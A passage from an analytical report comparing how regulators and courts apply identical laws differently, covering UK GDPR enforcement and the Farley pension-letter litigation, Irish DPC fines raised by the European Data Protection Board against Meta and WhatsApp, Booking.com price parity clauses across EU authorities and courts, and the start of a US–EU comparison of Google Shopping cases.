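Some of this reluctance is much older than Brexit. In 2012, Lord Justice Leveson's public inquiry into the press found "regulatory failure" at the ICO, which had been reluctant to use its powers despite ample evidence of problems. Leveson added that he could still see this attitude. According to Erdos on Inforrm, the first years of the GDPR raised hopes of a change. In October 2020, with the EU text still in force in Britain, the ICO fined British Airways £20 million.

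The later changes don't follow Brexit closely. The public sector policy came 18 months after the end of the transition and about six months after Edwards took office, and the sharp drop in reprimands came only in 2024–25. The change of leadership fits these dates at least as well as the loss of European supervision. Brexit may still have mattered by making it easier for an old habit to return, but the British figures alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

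### Compensation in the courts

In August 2019, Paymaster (trading as Equiniti), which administered the pensions of Sussex Police, posted more than 750 benefit statements to officers' old addresses. The statements contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. Paymaster had the new addresses, but its system used old ones. That October the ICO concluded that no further action was necessary. Britain was still a member state, so the ICO was applying the EU's own text.

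Hundreds of officers sued for compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of a breach of the law. Non-material damage includes distress. The officers said they had feared that criminals might get hold of their details, and the company replied that the matter was too trivial for a court. Article 82 sets no minimum level of harm, so the dispute raised the general question of whether judges may add one.

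#### Lloyd and Österreichische Post

Two earlier judgments seemed to conflict. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the claimant sued on behalf of millions of people whose data Google had allegedly used unlawfully. The claimant wanted a standard sum for each person's "loss of control" over their data, without proving what any of them had suffered. The Supreme Court refused because each person had to show financial or other material damage, or distress.

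The Court of Justice decided *Österreichische Post* in May 2023. An algorithm had inferred from social and demographic criteria that an Austrian man was likely to favour a certain political party. Nobody had passed the inference on, but he was offended and claimed compensation for upset and loss of confidence. Austrian courts rejected the claim because national law required the harm to reach a certain degree of seriousness. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, thought that mere upset should not count. The Court disagreed and held that national courts may not impose a threshold of seriousness, because Article 82 does not mention one and different national thresholds would make the law apply inconsistently.

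These judgments concern different laws. *Lloyd* was decided under the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament had written to implement an earlier EU directive, and the Supreme Court expressly left the GDPR out of its analysis. The judgments also agree on the main point in *Lloyd*, which was whether each person must prove harm, since the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The dispute in *Österreichische Post* was about whether the harm must be serious.

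#### The judges' choice in Farley

The High Court ruled on the pension statements in February 2024. It allowed only 14 claims to continue, those in which the officer had a real prospect of showing that someone else had opened and read the statement. The judge considered each of the others a "near miss", like a lorry almost hitting a pedestrian.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2025. Storing and printing data count as processing under the GDPR, so the officers did not have to prove that anyone had read the letters. On the threshold, the company argued that the European rulings did not bind British judges because they dated from after 2020. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, agreed but followed them anyway. He reasoned that Britain could make a political choice to diverge, but judges would need compelling legal reasons to do so. Parliament had kept identical language in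 the UK GDPR, and conflicting interpretations of the same words make the law less certain. He found the Advocate General's arguments somewhat attractive, but considered the Court of Justice's answer logical and sufficient.

He also adopted a limit from other European rulings. In the case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice had accepted that fear of misuse could count as damage, but only if the fear was well founded. In a case from Germany, a shop handed a customer's documents to the wrong person, who returned them within half an hour without noticing the personal data. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk could not support a claim. Warby concluded that each officer must give a specific, reasonable basis for fearing that somebody would open the letter and misuse what was in it.

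This may rule out many of the claims. Warby thought that a stranger was very unlikely to open a letter marked "Private and Confidential", and that few former police homes would have criminals living in them. Only 37 people had accepted the free fraud protection offered after the breach. One officer had a more specific worry, because his statement went to a house owned by the parents of a former partner he had argued with over money. The Court of Appeal sent the claims back for individual assessment. A British court that follows European law on this point may therefore still award most of the officers nothing, and a German court might do the same.

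The company appealed to the UK Supreme Court, whose case page, *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), identifies the issue as whether a threshold of seriousness applies. Five justices, including Lord Leggatt, who wrote the *Lloyd* judgment, heard the appeal on 7 and 8 October 2026. The company argued that trivial breaches cannot attract compensation, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes the fear that a ruling for the officers would expose businesses to a "raft" of small claims. On 10 October the court listed the case as awaiting judgment, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

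### Whether regulator and courts moved apart

The Supreme Court has yet to rule, but so far the courts have stayed close to the European reading, while the regulator has used its formal powers less. *Farley* is the clearest example of the courts' approach, because the judges were free to diverge and gave reasons for not doing so. The Upper Tribunal also drew on European material in its Clearview ruling.

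The courts do not seem to have forced the ICO into caution either. In February 2026, the ICO welcomed a Court of Appeal ruling that restored a clear reading of the duty to keep data secure, in a case about its fine on the retailer DSG. Rose (2026) reports in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach* that a tribunal upheld a £60,000 fine on a law firm in November 2026 and agreed that deterrence justified part of the amount. Litigation is slow, however, and the prospect of a dispute lasting several years could discourage officials even if they expect to win. TikTok was still contesting its April 2023 fine before the Upper Tribunal in May 2026.

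The regulator and the courts also differ less over what the law means than over how to use it. At the Court of Appeal's prompting, the ICO intervened in *Farley* and argued that British judges should follow the Court of Justice and reject a threshold. The ICO had closed its own file on the pension letters, but it supported a reading under which the officers could still sue. It saw no conflict, since its lawyers proposed that courts handle small claims through ordinary case management.

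The officers have therefore spent more than five years in litigation without a trial. If the Supreme Court adopts a threshold, British judges will have clearly departed from the European reading of Article 82 for the first time. People with minor complaints will then be less likely to get a remedy from the regulator or the courts.

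## Ireland's GDPR cases and the fines that changed on review

Clearview had no office in the EU, so each authority could judge it separately. When a company has an EU headquarters, the data protection authority in that country handles its cross-border cases for the others, under a rule often called the one-stop shop. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and many other large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often handles their cases. BNN Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the DPC had at least 28 open investigations into technology companies, ten of them into Facebook.

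The rule lets one national regulator's habits affect the entire EU, but the other authorities can object to its decisions. The cases in which they objected are useful because they show both what Ireland proposed and how other regulators assessed the same file.

### How a dispute reaches the Board

The lead authority investigates and then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what should change and how the draft would endanger people's rights. If the lead authority doesn't accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit.

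The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can extend this by another month. If it still hasn't decided, it can do so by a simple majority. Its decision binds the lead authority, which then has a month to issue its own final decision. In the three cases below, the Board required a fine or a higher fine but left Ireland to set the amount.

| File | Ireland's draft fine | Final fine | Main disagreement |
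|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information | €30–50 million | €225 million (2021) | How to count several breaches, and whether turnover affects the size of a fine |
| Facebook and Instagram advertising | €28–36 million and €18–23 million | €210 million and €180 million (2022–23) | Whether a contract can justify targeted advertising |
| Meta's data transfers to the United States | None | €1.2 billion (2023) | Whether an order to stop was enough |

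The fines Ireland proposed totalled at most €109 million, and the final fines totalled €1.815 billion. But these cases were exceptional. By January 2023, the Board had settled disputes in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases (The Irish Times, 2023). The Board is also not an independent court of appeal, because its members include the authorities that objected. Its decisions therefore show what most European regulators thought, which may not be what the law requires.

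### WhatsApp and the arithmetic of fines

The DPC opened its WhatsApp inquiry in December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users and a request from Germany. Non-users had an interest because WhatsApp could process their phone numbers if they were in a user's contacts. The DPC concluded that WhatsApp had given users only 59% of the information the GDPR requires and non-users none. It considered the breaches very serious but proposed a fine of €30–50 million.

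The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records that eight authorities objected. The DPC suggested compromises, but none satisfied all eight. The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) sets out the arguments in detail.

One dispute was about how to cap the total fine when a company breaks several provisions in the same or linked processing. Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, the total "shall not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The DPC took this to mean that it should work out a fine for each breach and impose only the one for the gravest. German, French and Portuguese authorities thought that "the amount specified" meant the legal maximum for that type of breach, so the fines could be added together up to that limit. Suppose three breaches deserve fines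 of €10 million, €15 million and €20 million, the €20 million fine is for the gravest, and the legal maximum is above €45 million. The company would pay €20 million under the DPC's reading and up to €45 million under the other.

The Board chose the second reading, because under the first a company would pay no more for several breaches than for one. The DPC replied that its reading was the literal one and that an authority could still raise a fine that was too low to deter. It also said that the authorities had never agreed on how to read the provision and had applied it in very different ways. If so, the divergence extended well beyond Ireland and predated the WhatsApp dispute.

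The authorities also disagreed about how turnover should affect the fine. They agreed that it determines the maximum, but the DPC thought it had no further role in the calculation. The German federal authority called the proposed fine "hardly noticeable for the undertaking" and calculated that it came to at most 11 cents per person affected. It wanted a penalty of at least several percent of annual profit. Its argument relied on a company's "sensitivity to punishment", which the DPC dismissed as a principle of German law with no place in EU law.

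This exchange supports Legrand's view that interpreters bring meaning from their own legal systems. The GDPR requires every fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and German and Irish officials interpreted this differently. The Board agreed with Germany that turnover could affect the size of the fine, but relied on EU competition law instead of the German principle.

The Board also added breaches that were not in the DPC's draft. WhatsApp converted non-users' phone numbers into codes, which the DPC had accepted as anonymous. The Board decided that the stored codes, together with the numbers of the users connected to them, were still personal data. At Italy's request, it also found a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency. When the DPC recalculated the fine, it assigned €90 million of the final €225 million to the transparency principle breach.

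The Board agreed with the strictest authorities on only some points. It rejected arguments from Hungary and Italy that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally, and it approved the DPC's assessment of most of the factors that determine how serious a breach is. It also dismissed Poland's complaint about the size of the fine, because Poland had not explained the risk to people's rights.

WhatsApp sued over the Board's decision, but in December 2022 the EU's General Court held that the company could challenge only the final Irish decision, and only in a national court. The Court of Justice reversed this in February 2026. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision affected WhatsApp directly because it left the Irish authority no discretion over the points it settled. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules. The Court of Justice's ruling could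 also clear the way for appeals by Meta and TikTok, according to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026). If the judges reject the Board's approach to fines, the lower Irish figure may prove to have been closer to the law.

### Advertising as part of a contract

The WhatsApp dispute was largely about the size of the penalty, while in the advertising cases the authorities disagreed about whether Meta's central business practice was legal.

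The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has a legal basis. One basis is the person's consent. Another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with that person, as when a shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel. Several authorities noted that Meta had relied on consent for targeted advertising until 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and then switched to contract. Instagram users had to accept the new terms or delete their accounts. The group noyb helped users complain the same day. A Belgian user's complaint about Instagram went to the Belgian authority, which sent it to Ireland within a week.

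The DPC accepted Meta's use of contract in principle. It reasoned that Instagram's terms described a personalised service that included relevant advertising, and that a reasonable user would understand this as part of the bargain. The Board had said in its guidelines that such advertising is generally not necessary for a contract, but the DPC replied that guidelines could not settle every case. It also thought that a data protection authority should not decide what performing a contract requires.

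The DPC did find that Instagram users could not work out from Meta's explanations which data it used for which purpose and on what legal basis. It proposed a fine of €18–23 million for these transparency failures, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023). Its draft decision on Facebook reached a similar conclusion and proposed €28–36 million, according to The National Law Review's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity* (2021).

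Authorities from ten countries objected in each case. In the Instagram case, those from nine rejected the argument from contract. Some pointed out that Meta had promised targeted advertising to advertisers, not to users, and could run a social network without it. The German and Dutch authorities asked how users could have agreed to a contract that Meta had explained so poorly. The two Irish findings are compatible if users knew that advertising paid for the service but not how Meta used their data. But that kind of agreement is a weak basis for using personal data so extensively.

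Several authorities also thought the proposed Instagram fine was too small. The German and French authorities calculated that it was about 0.03% of Meta's worldwide turnover and less than 1% of the legal maximum. The Dutch authority noted that Meta could earn the money back in a few hours. The authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, added that Meta had already set aside €1 billion for risks that included data protection fines.

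In December 2022 the Board decided that Meta could not rely on contract for this advertising. It ordered the DPC to find that Meta had no valid legal basis and had treated users unfairly, to raise the fine significantly, and to make Meta comply within three months. The DPC then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, as RTÉ's *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m by Irish data watchdog* reports. The highest fines the DPC had proposed for the two services totalled less than a sixth of that amount.

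#### Evidence nobody had collected

Some authorities also wanted to know whether Meta used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The Irish DPC had not collected enough evidence to answer this, so the Board told it to carry out a new investigation.

The DPC refused, arguing that the Board had no power to order an "open-ended and speculative investigation" (quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches*), and took the Board to court. The General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025, so the DPC had to reopen three complaints, according to TechCentral.ie's *DPC forced to reinvestigate GDPR complaints by European court* (2025). The complaints were by then more than six years old. Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, told Silicon Republic that the DPC was "a master of grotesque sidesteps and loops in procedures".

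In this kind of review, other authorities can correct a legal conclusion or a fine in a few months, but they depend on the lead authority to collect the evidence. In the WhatsApp case, the Board could not decide two alleged breaches because the file contained too little about them. A lead authority that investigates narrowly can therefore limit the outcome even when the other authorities would be stricter.

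### A breach without a fine

The third case is the cleanest comparison, because the regulators agreed that Meta had broken the law. In July 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on the risks to Europeans of having their data sent to the United States. Meta kept transferring Facebook data there under standard contract clauses and some extra safeguards. In a July 2022 draft, the DPC found these inadequate and proposed that Meta suspend the transfers.

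The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2023) announced that all the other authorities accepted both conclusions. Only four of the 47 authorities consulted objected to the remedy. All four wanted a fine, and two also wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already transferred. The DPC replied that any measure beyond the suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary".

The Board decided in April 2023 that a fine was required, and the DPC then imposed one of €1.2 billion, the largest under the GDPR up to that time. The DPC also gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing the earlier data in the United States. In the European Data Protection Board's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), the Board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the infringement very serious.

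Meta would have paid no fine if the four authorities that formally objected to the absence of one had stayed silent. Those four could not have won the vote by themselves, so others must have supported a fine without formally objecting. An authority's silence about a draft is therefore weak evidence that it agrees. The hundreds of undisputed cases are harder to interpret as a result, since authorities may have accepted some drafts only because objecting was too much trouble.

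### Why Ireland proposed less

A shortage of resources could explain part of the delay. The DPC opened the Instagram inquiry in August 2018 but did not send its draft to the other authorities until April 2022. The preliminary draft decision came 11 months after the final inquiry report. The Board resolved the dispute within four months of receiving it. The DPC had ten Facebook investigations open at once and may well have had too few people for the work, though some steps also gave the parties time to respond.

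A shortage of resources is a poor explanation for the size of the fines. By the time the DPC chose them, it had investigated the facts and found serious breaches, and a higher figure would have required little extra work. More staff would not have changed its view that a contract could justify targeted advertising. Britain's ICO has more than a thousand staff and still rarely takes formal action, which is another reason to doubt that money alone produces stricter enforcement. However, a larger fine makes a long and expensive court case more likely, so a regulator with a small legal budget could have a financial reason to be cautious.

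The DPC considered how its decisions would hold up in court. When Italy wanted it to give more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation of WhatsApp, the DPC said this would make its decision harder to defend before Irish judges. An Irish court had also suspended the inquiry into data transfers until May 2021. Yet the DPC defended its approach to fines mainly as the correct reading of the GDPR, so fear of losing in court can explain only part of its restraint.

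Critics often suspect that Ireland wants to protect companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. The three cases fit this suspicion, as does an earlier one in which the DPC also raised a fine on Twitter, to €450,000, after other regulators intervened (Gadgets 360, 2021). But all these companies had their EU headquarters in Ireland, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the DPC would have treated a small local firm more strictly. The DPC's proposal to suspend Meta's transatlantic transfers is also difficult to explain as protection, since it threatened the way the company ran Facebook in Europe. The other authorities had incentives too, because a large fine on Meta carried less economic risk for a country that did not host its headquarters.

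The evidence best fits the explanation that the DPC had a settled view of what fines are for. In the WhatsApp case, it said a proportionate fine should be the minimum needed to achieve the GDPR's aims. In the transfers case, it thought an order to stop was enough without a fine. The cases involved different breaches and were more than a year apart, but the DPC applied much the same principle to both. Its critics started from the company's size and asked how large a penalty would deter it. Both approaches have some support in the GDPR, which requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive.

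The DPC also had reason to object to the idea that it was failing to apply common rules, because on several points no common rule existed until the Board made one. After the advertising decisions, the DPC stressed that only a "subset" of regulators had objected to its position. Jelinek said the decision to overrule Ireland was clear but was not an attack on the country or its regulator.

### New procedural rules

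In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases, partly in response to these problems. The Irish law firm Matheson describes complaints about slow handling and inconsistent national procedures. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, but it applies only to complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027.

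The EU's new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases set common conditions for accepting a complaint, so one authority cannot reject a complaint for lacking information that another would not have requested. They also strengthen the rights of complainants and companies during an investigation and set binding deadlines, as CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains. These changes should reduce differences in the early stages of applying the law, especially in how long people wait, and make a delay like the one in the Instagram case harder to defend.

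The deadlines do not add investigators, and an authority could meet them by examining less. According to Mondaq, another provision lets authorities close a complaint early if the alleged breach has already stopped, although the complainant can object. This could clear backlogs of simple disputes, but it could also let a lenient authority settle cases that a stricter one would pursue to a fine.

Common procedures will not settle disagreements like those between Ireland and the Board, because two authorities can follow the same timetable and still differ over whether advertising is necessary for a contract or whether a breach deserves a fine. The regulation also leaves investigations with national authorities, whereas the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

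The regulation will create a natural experiment from 2027, because its deadlines will apply only to cross-border cases, while the same officials will handle domestic cases under the same GDPR without them. If cross-border cases speed up and domestic ones continue at their old pace, better procedure will have helped. If domestic cases instead slow down by a similar amount, the authorities will probably have just moved staff from domestic to cross-border cases, and the main constraint will have been a shortage of staff.

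## Antitrust: hotel booking contracts and Google's shopping results

The Irish cases ended in common European decisions because other data protection authorities could outvote Ireland. EU competition law has no such vote. National competition authorities apply the same treaty articles to their own markets. The European Commission can take over a case, but it seldom does. Between 2013 and 2015, four national authorities examined Booking.com's hotel contracts under the same article and settled on two different remedies.

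American monopoly law resembles European law but is worded differently, so a comparison of how the two treated Google has to allow for that. Unlike the Booking.com dispute, American law also provides an example of successive officials enforcing one statute, now more than a century old, very differently.

### One room at three prices

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it makes the market more efficient, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A Commission regulation automatically exempts many contracts between firms at different levels of a supply chain if neither side's market share exceeds 30%.

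Booking.com, a Dutch company, lists hotel rooms and takes a commission on each booking. Hotels set their own prices, but for years Booking.com's contracts restricted them from offering lower prices elsewhere. Lawyers call such terms price parity clauses. Covington's *ECJ's preliminary ruling Booking.com's parity clauses are not ancillary restraints* (2024) describes two versions. A wide clause forbids a hotel from offering better prices or terms on any other sales channel, while a narrow clause forbids this only on the hotel's own direct channel.

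Suppose a hotel wants to keep €72 from each night's stay. Booking.com takes 20% commission, a smaller platform takes 10%, and a sale on the hotel's own website costs nothing.

| Where the guest books | Commission | Price that leaves the hotel €72 | Under a wide clause | Under a narrow clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 20% | €90 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Smaller platform | 10% | €80 | Forbidden | Allowed |
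| Hotel's website | None | €72 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the wide clause, a hotel that charges €90 on Booking.com must charge at least €90 everywhere. The smaller platform takes a commission of €9 per night instead of Booking.com's €18, but guests see the same price on both and have no reason to switch. Since a rival can't attract guests by cutting its commission, Booking.com has little reason to cut its own.

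The narrow clause allows the hotel to charge €80 on the smaller platform, but its own website must stay at €90. Few hotels want their own website to be the more expensive place to book, so most will charge €90 on all three channels. The narrow clause will then have much the same effect as the wide one.

Booking.com argued in its defence that it needed protection from what it called "free-rider" bookings, according to DW. A guest could find a hotel on Booking.com and then book more cheaply on the hotel's own website, so the platform would earn no commission.

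### Two remedies for the same clause

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 19 September 2024* recounts how the dispute began. In December 2013, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, banned a wide clause used by HRS, a rival of Booking.com, and a Düsseldorf court dismissed HRS's appeal in January 2015. Meanwhile, Booking.com negotiated with the French, Italian and Swedish authorities and promised to replace its own wide clause with a narrow one, which it did throughout the EU from July 2015.

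The Bundeskartellamt banned the narrow clause as well in December 2015. It found that the clause restricted competition between hotels and between platforms. Booking.com's market share was too large for the automatic exemption, and in the authority's view the clause did not meet the conditions for an individual one.

The authorities had similar concerns about the clauses but used different procedures. The EU competition authorities' *Report on the monitoring exercise* contrasts Germany's "prohibition approach" with the "commitments approach" of the other three. When an authority accepts commitments, the company promises to change its conduct and the authority closes the case without ruling that the company broke the law. Skift's *Hotels still afraid to take on Expedia and Booking.com despite rule changes* (2017) reports Booking.com's statement that more than 25 national authorities had accepted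 its narrow clause. But an authority may accept a promise because it is a quick improvement, so acceptance is weaker evidence that the clause is lawful than a ruling would be.

Regulator culture, here a preference for negotiation over prohibition, explains the split better than resources or national economic interest. All four authorities had the resources to investigate and obtain a remedy. None had Booking.com's headquarters to protect, and all had hotels that stood to gain from a ban. The Bundeskartellamt may also have felt more confident than the others because it had just won the HRS case in court, although that case concerned a wide clause.

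In August 2015, a month after the negotiated narrow clause took effect, the French *Loi Macron* voided all price parity clauses between hotels and booking platforms. Austria did the same in November 2016 through its law on unfair competition, and Belgium and Italy also passed bans. Article 101 had not changed, but the legal texts were no longer the same across countries, so later French outcomes are not different readings of Article 101.

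The French ban also had a gap between text and practice. Enforcement relied on private lawsuits, and it was unclear whether the ban covered parity that a hotel accepted voluntarily. Booking.com still required narrow parity from French hotels that joined its preferred partner programme, which offers hotels better visibility.

### What hotels did with their freedom

In 2016, ten national authorities and the Commission's competition department studied whether these measures had changed the market. The ten came from Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They sent questionnaires to about 16,000 hotels, obtained price data from at least one website that compares booking platforms, and collected prices directly from Booking.com, Expedia and HRS.

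The survey found that 47% of hotels didn't know that Booking.com and Expedia had changed or dropped their clauses. Since the change, 79% had not charged different prices on different platforms. Some saw no reason to, and others feared that a platform would punish them by ranking them lower in its search results. As the worked example suggests, hotels also disliked making their own website more expensive than a platform, and 80% had not done so.

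The national difference was clearer on hotels' own websites. In the eight countries where the narrow clause still applied, 35% of hotels said they undercut the platforms there, although the clause forbade it. In France and Germany, where it did not apply, the combined figure was 59%. A difference in this direction is expected given the law, but France contributed only 93 replies and Germany 1,113, so unless the authorities weighted the answers, the combined figure mostly describes Germany. Hotels were also suing over these clauses at the time, which may have affected their answers.

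The authorities compared changes over time at European hotels with those at hotels in Canada, where they knew of no change to the clauses. The data covered 4,608 hotels from February 2015 to September 2016. A hotel counted as charging different prices if one platform's price differed from another's by more than 5%. Suppose the share of searches showing such a difference rises from 30% to 34% in a European country but falls from 30% to 24% in Canada. The method assumes the European share would also have fallen by 6 points under the old clause, so it attributes a 10-point increase to the new one.

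By this measure, the switch to narrow clauses increased price differences by 15.5 percentage points in Italy, 12.6 in Sweden and 10.2 in Germany. The Dutch estimate, 3 points, was too small to distinguish from chance. In France, where the switch coincided with the *Loi Macron*, the increase was 8.7 points. Germany's ban on the narrow clause added another 3.5 points. A complete ban therefore did not have an obviously larger effect than the switch to narrow clauses, although the authorities warned against comparing countries in this way.

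These estimates depend heavily on the comparison with Canada. The authorities saw no sudden change in any European country when the clauses changed, while price differences in Canada began to decline in the summer of 2015. If something specific to Canada caused that decline, the method overstates the European effect. The authorities tested the assumption that the two regions had been following similar trends and found no reason to reject it. The effect also came mainly from hotel chains. Among independent hotels, only those in Italy showed a statistically significant increase.

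Some of the price differences arose because platforms were offering different products. For example, one might include breakfast while another did not. When the authorities checked 11,059 hotels directly, they found that the room type or booking conditions also differed in roughly half of the cases where prices did. The frequency of price differences did not vary significantly between countries.

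Ninety per cent of hotels reported no change in their basic commission rate between July 2015 and June 2016, and only 3% had offered a platform lower room prices in return for a lower commission. The study also weakened the free-riding argument. If more guests were finding hotels on a platform and booking elsewhere, the share of visits that led to a booking should have fallen, but platform data showed no such fall, even in France and Germany.

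The heads of the authorities met in February 2017 to discuss the findings and agreed to keep the sector under review (European Competition Network, *Outcome of the meeting of ECN DGs on 17-02-2017*, 2017). Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, reported that both remedies had generally improved competition and that hotels needed more time to use them. A year was a short time, especially when nearly half of hotels had not heard of the changes. But the study is still a reason not to infer a large difference in behaviour from a large difference in legal outcomes.

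### The same clause before four courts

Booking.com appealed the German ban. In June 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf agreed that the narrow clause restricted competition but annulled the ban. It considered the clause an ancillary restraint, a restriction that falls outside Article 101 because a legitimate arrangement cannot work without it. The judges thought it unfair for hotels to advertise on Booking.com and then use lower prices to draw its customers to their own websites.

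The ruling brought Germany into line with its neighbours, and Heinz (2019), in *Booking.com's „narrow" MFN clauses now also permissible in Germany*, called it a "(preliminary) end to a long saga of diverging enforcement". The Düsseldorf court had not allowed a further appeal, but the Bundeskartellamt still got its case before the Federal Court of Justice, which restored the ban in May 2021. That court saw no proof that Booking.com would become unprofitable without the clause, so the clause couldn't be an ancillary restraint. In six years the clause had gone from unlawful to lawful and back in one country, under the same article and the same authority's decision. Regulator culture cannot explain those reversals, because the Bundeskartellamt held the same position throughout.

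Neither court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for its interpretation, according to that Court's *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (2024). The question reached it through the Netherlands instead. In October 2020 Booking.com sued German hotels in an Amsterdam court, seeking a declaration that its clauses were lawful and that it owed the hotels nothing. The hotels countersued, and that court referred the question in 2023.

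The hotels and the German government objected that German decisions had already settled the matter. But under an EU directive on competition damages, the weight of such decisions depends on where the damages case is heard. A final finding by the Bundeskartellamt is irrefutable in a German court, while a Dutch court may treat it only as prima facie evidence, which the company can try to rebut.

The Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 (case C-264/23) that neither clause was an ancillary restraint. Such a restraint must be indispensable to the main activity, and it is not enough that the activity would be harder or less profitable without it. The Court gave the sale of a business as an example. A temporary ban on competing makes the sale possible, because otherwise the seller could immediately win back the old customers and the buyer would have bought very little. Booking.com had continued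 to operate in the countries that banned parity clauses, so the divergence between member states provided evidence for resolving it, by showing that the clauses were not indispensable.

The ruling left national judges to decide whether the clauses brought enough benefits to qualify for an exemption and how to define the market. The market definition matters because the automatic exemption has a 30% market share limit. In the authorities' survey, platforms made 41% of hotel sales in the first half of 2016. A platform with 60% of those sales would be far above the limit if the market included only platforms. If the market also included telephone bookings and hotels' own websites, its share would be about 25%, and the exemption could apply.

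#### Berlin and Amsterdam after the ruling

The two national courts hearing damages claims still proceeded differently. In December 2025, a Berlin court held Booking.com liable in principle to 1,099 of 1,288 plaintiffs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Berlin Regional Court II ruled Booking is liable*. That judgment was not yet final in March 2026, when the Amsterdam court issued an interim ruling. Hotelverband Deutschland (IHA)'s *Bezirksgericht Amsterdam will Sach- und Rechtsfragen eigenständig entscheiden* (2026) reports that the Dutch judges no longer accepted the ancillary restraint defence and rejected Booking.com's argument that some claims were too old. But they wanted to assess the facts themselves rather than rely on the German findings alone.

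The German hotel association, which supports the claimants, thinks this breaches the damages directive. Booking.com presents the ruling as a partial victory and says the judges questioned how German authorities had defined the market (Hospitality Today, *Booking claims partial legal win in hotel parity dispute*, 2026). *Booking sees Dutch court find that hoteliers' damage claim falls short* (Crofts, 2026) adds that hotels must show "more clearly" that clauses used between 2006 and 2016 harmed them. The Court of Justice had made the legal test uniform, but the Dutch judges still wanted evidence that the Berlin judges had not required.

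A later judgment supports the narrower market definition. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to let Booking.com's parent buy Etraveli, an online flight agency. The judges accepted that Booking already dominated the market for online hotel agencies (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Das Gericht bestätigt das Verbot der Übernahme der Etraveli Group durch Booking*, 2026). The Amsterdam claims concern earlier years, so this finding does not settle them.

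Booking.com stopped using the clauses in the EU in 2024, but claims for past losses are still growing. *Collective action against Booking.com*, a paper by the European hotel association HOTREC, argues that the clauses inflated commissions and distorted hotels' direct sales. Another 18,135 hotels have joined a collective action in Amsterdam over clauses used between 2004 and 2024. The first hearing should take place in 2027, according to vimatisko.gr's *Booking.com* (2026).

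### Google's shopping results under two similar laws

The disputes over Google's shopping results in the United States and Europe involved nearly the same conduct. When people searched for a product, Google showed offers from its own price comparison service, often with pictures, in a box near the top of the page. Links to competing comparison services appeared further down, and Google's algorithms could demote them.

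The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated this as possible search bias. In January 2013 all five commissioners voted to close that part of the inquiry, concluding that Google had probably introduced the changes to improve its results, even if rivals lost visitors as a consequence. The FTC's legal staff had considered search bias a close question in a 2012 internal report, later leaked to the press, but had not recommended suing over it.

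The European Commission reached the opposite result. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search and ordered it to treat competing comparison services equally. The General Court upheld the fine in 2021, as did the Court of Justice in September 2024.

Yet the European case almost ended in a settlement. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, negotiated three sets of promises with Google and was ready to accept the third in February 2014. After complainants objected, he asked for more, and his successor, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges in April 2015. Both commissioners worked from the same text, with largely the same staff and file. If the 2014 settlement had gone through, Google would have paid no fine in either Europe or the United States.

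#### How much the wording explains

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act makes it an offence to "monopolize", or attempt to monopolize, any part of trade. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits "any abuse" of a "dominant position", so it applies only to firms that are already dominant. It lists examples of abuse, including unfair prices and unequal treatment of trading partners. The Sherman Act has no such list, and American courts allow a lawful monopolist to charge high prices.

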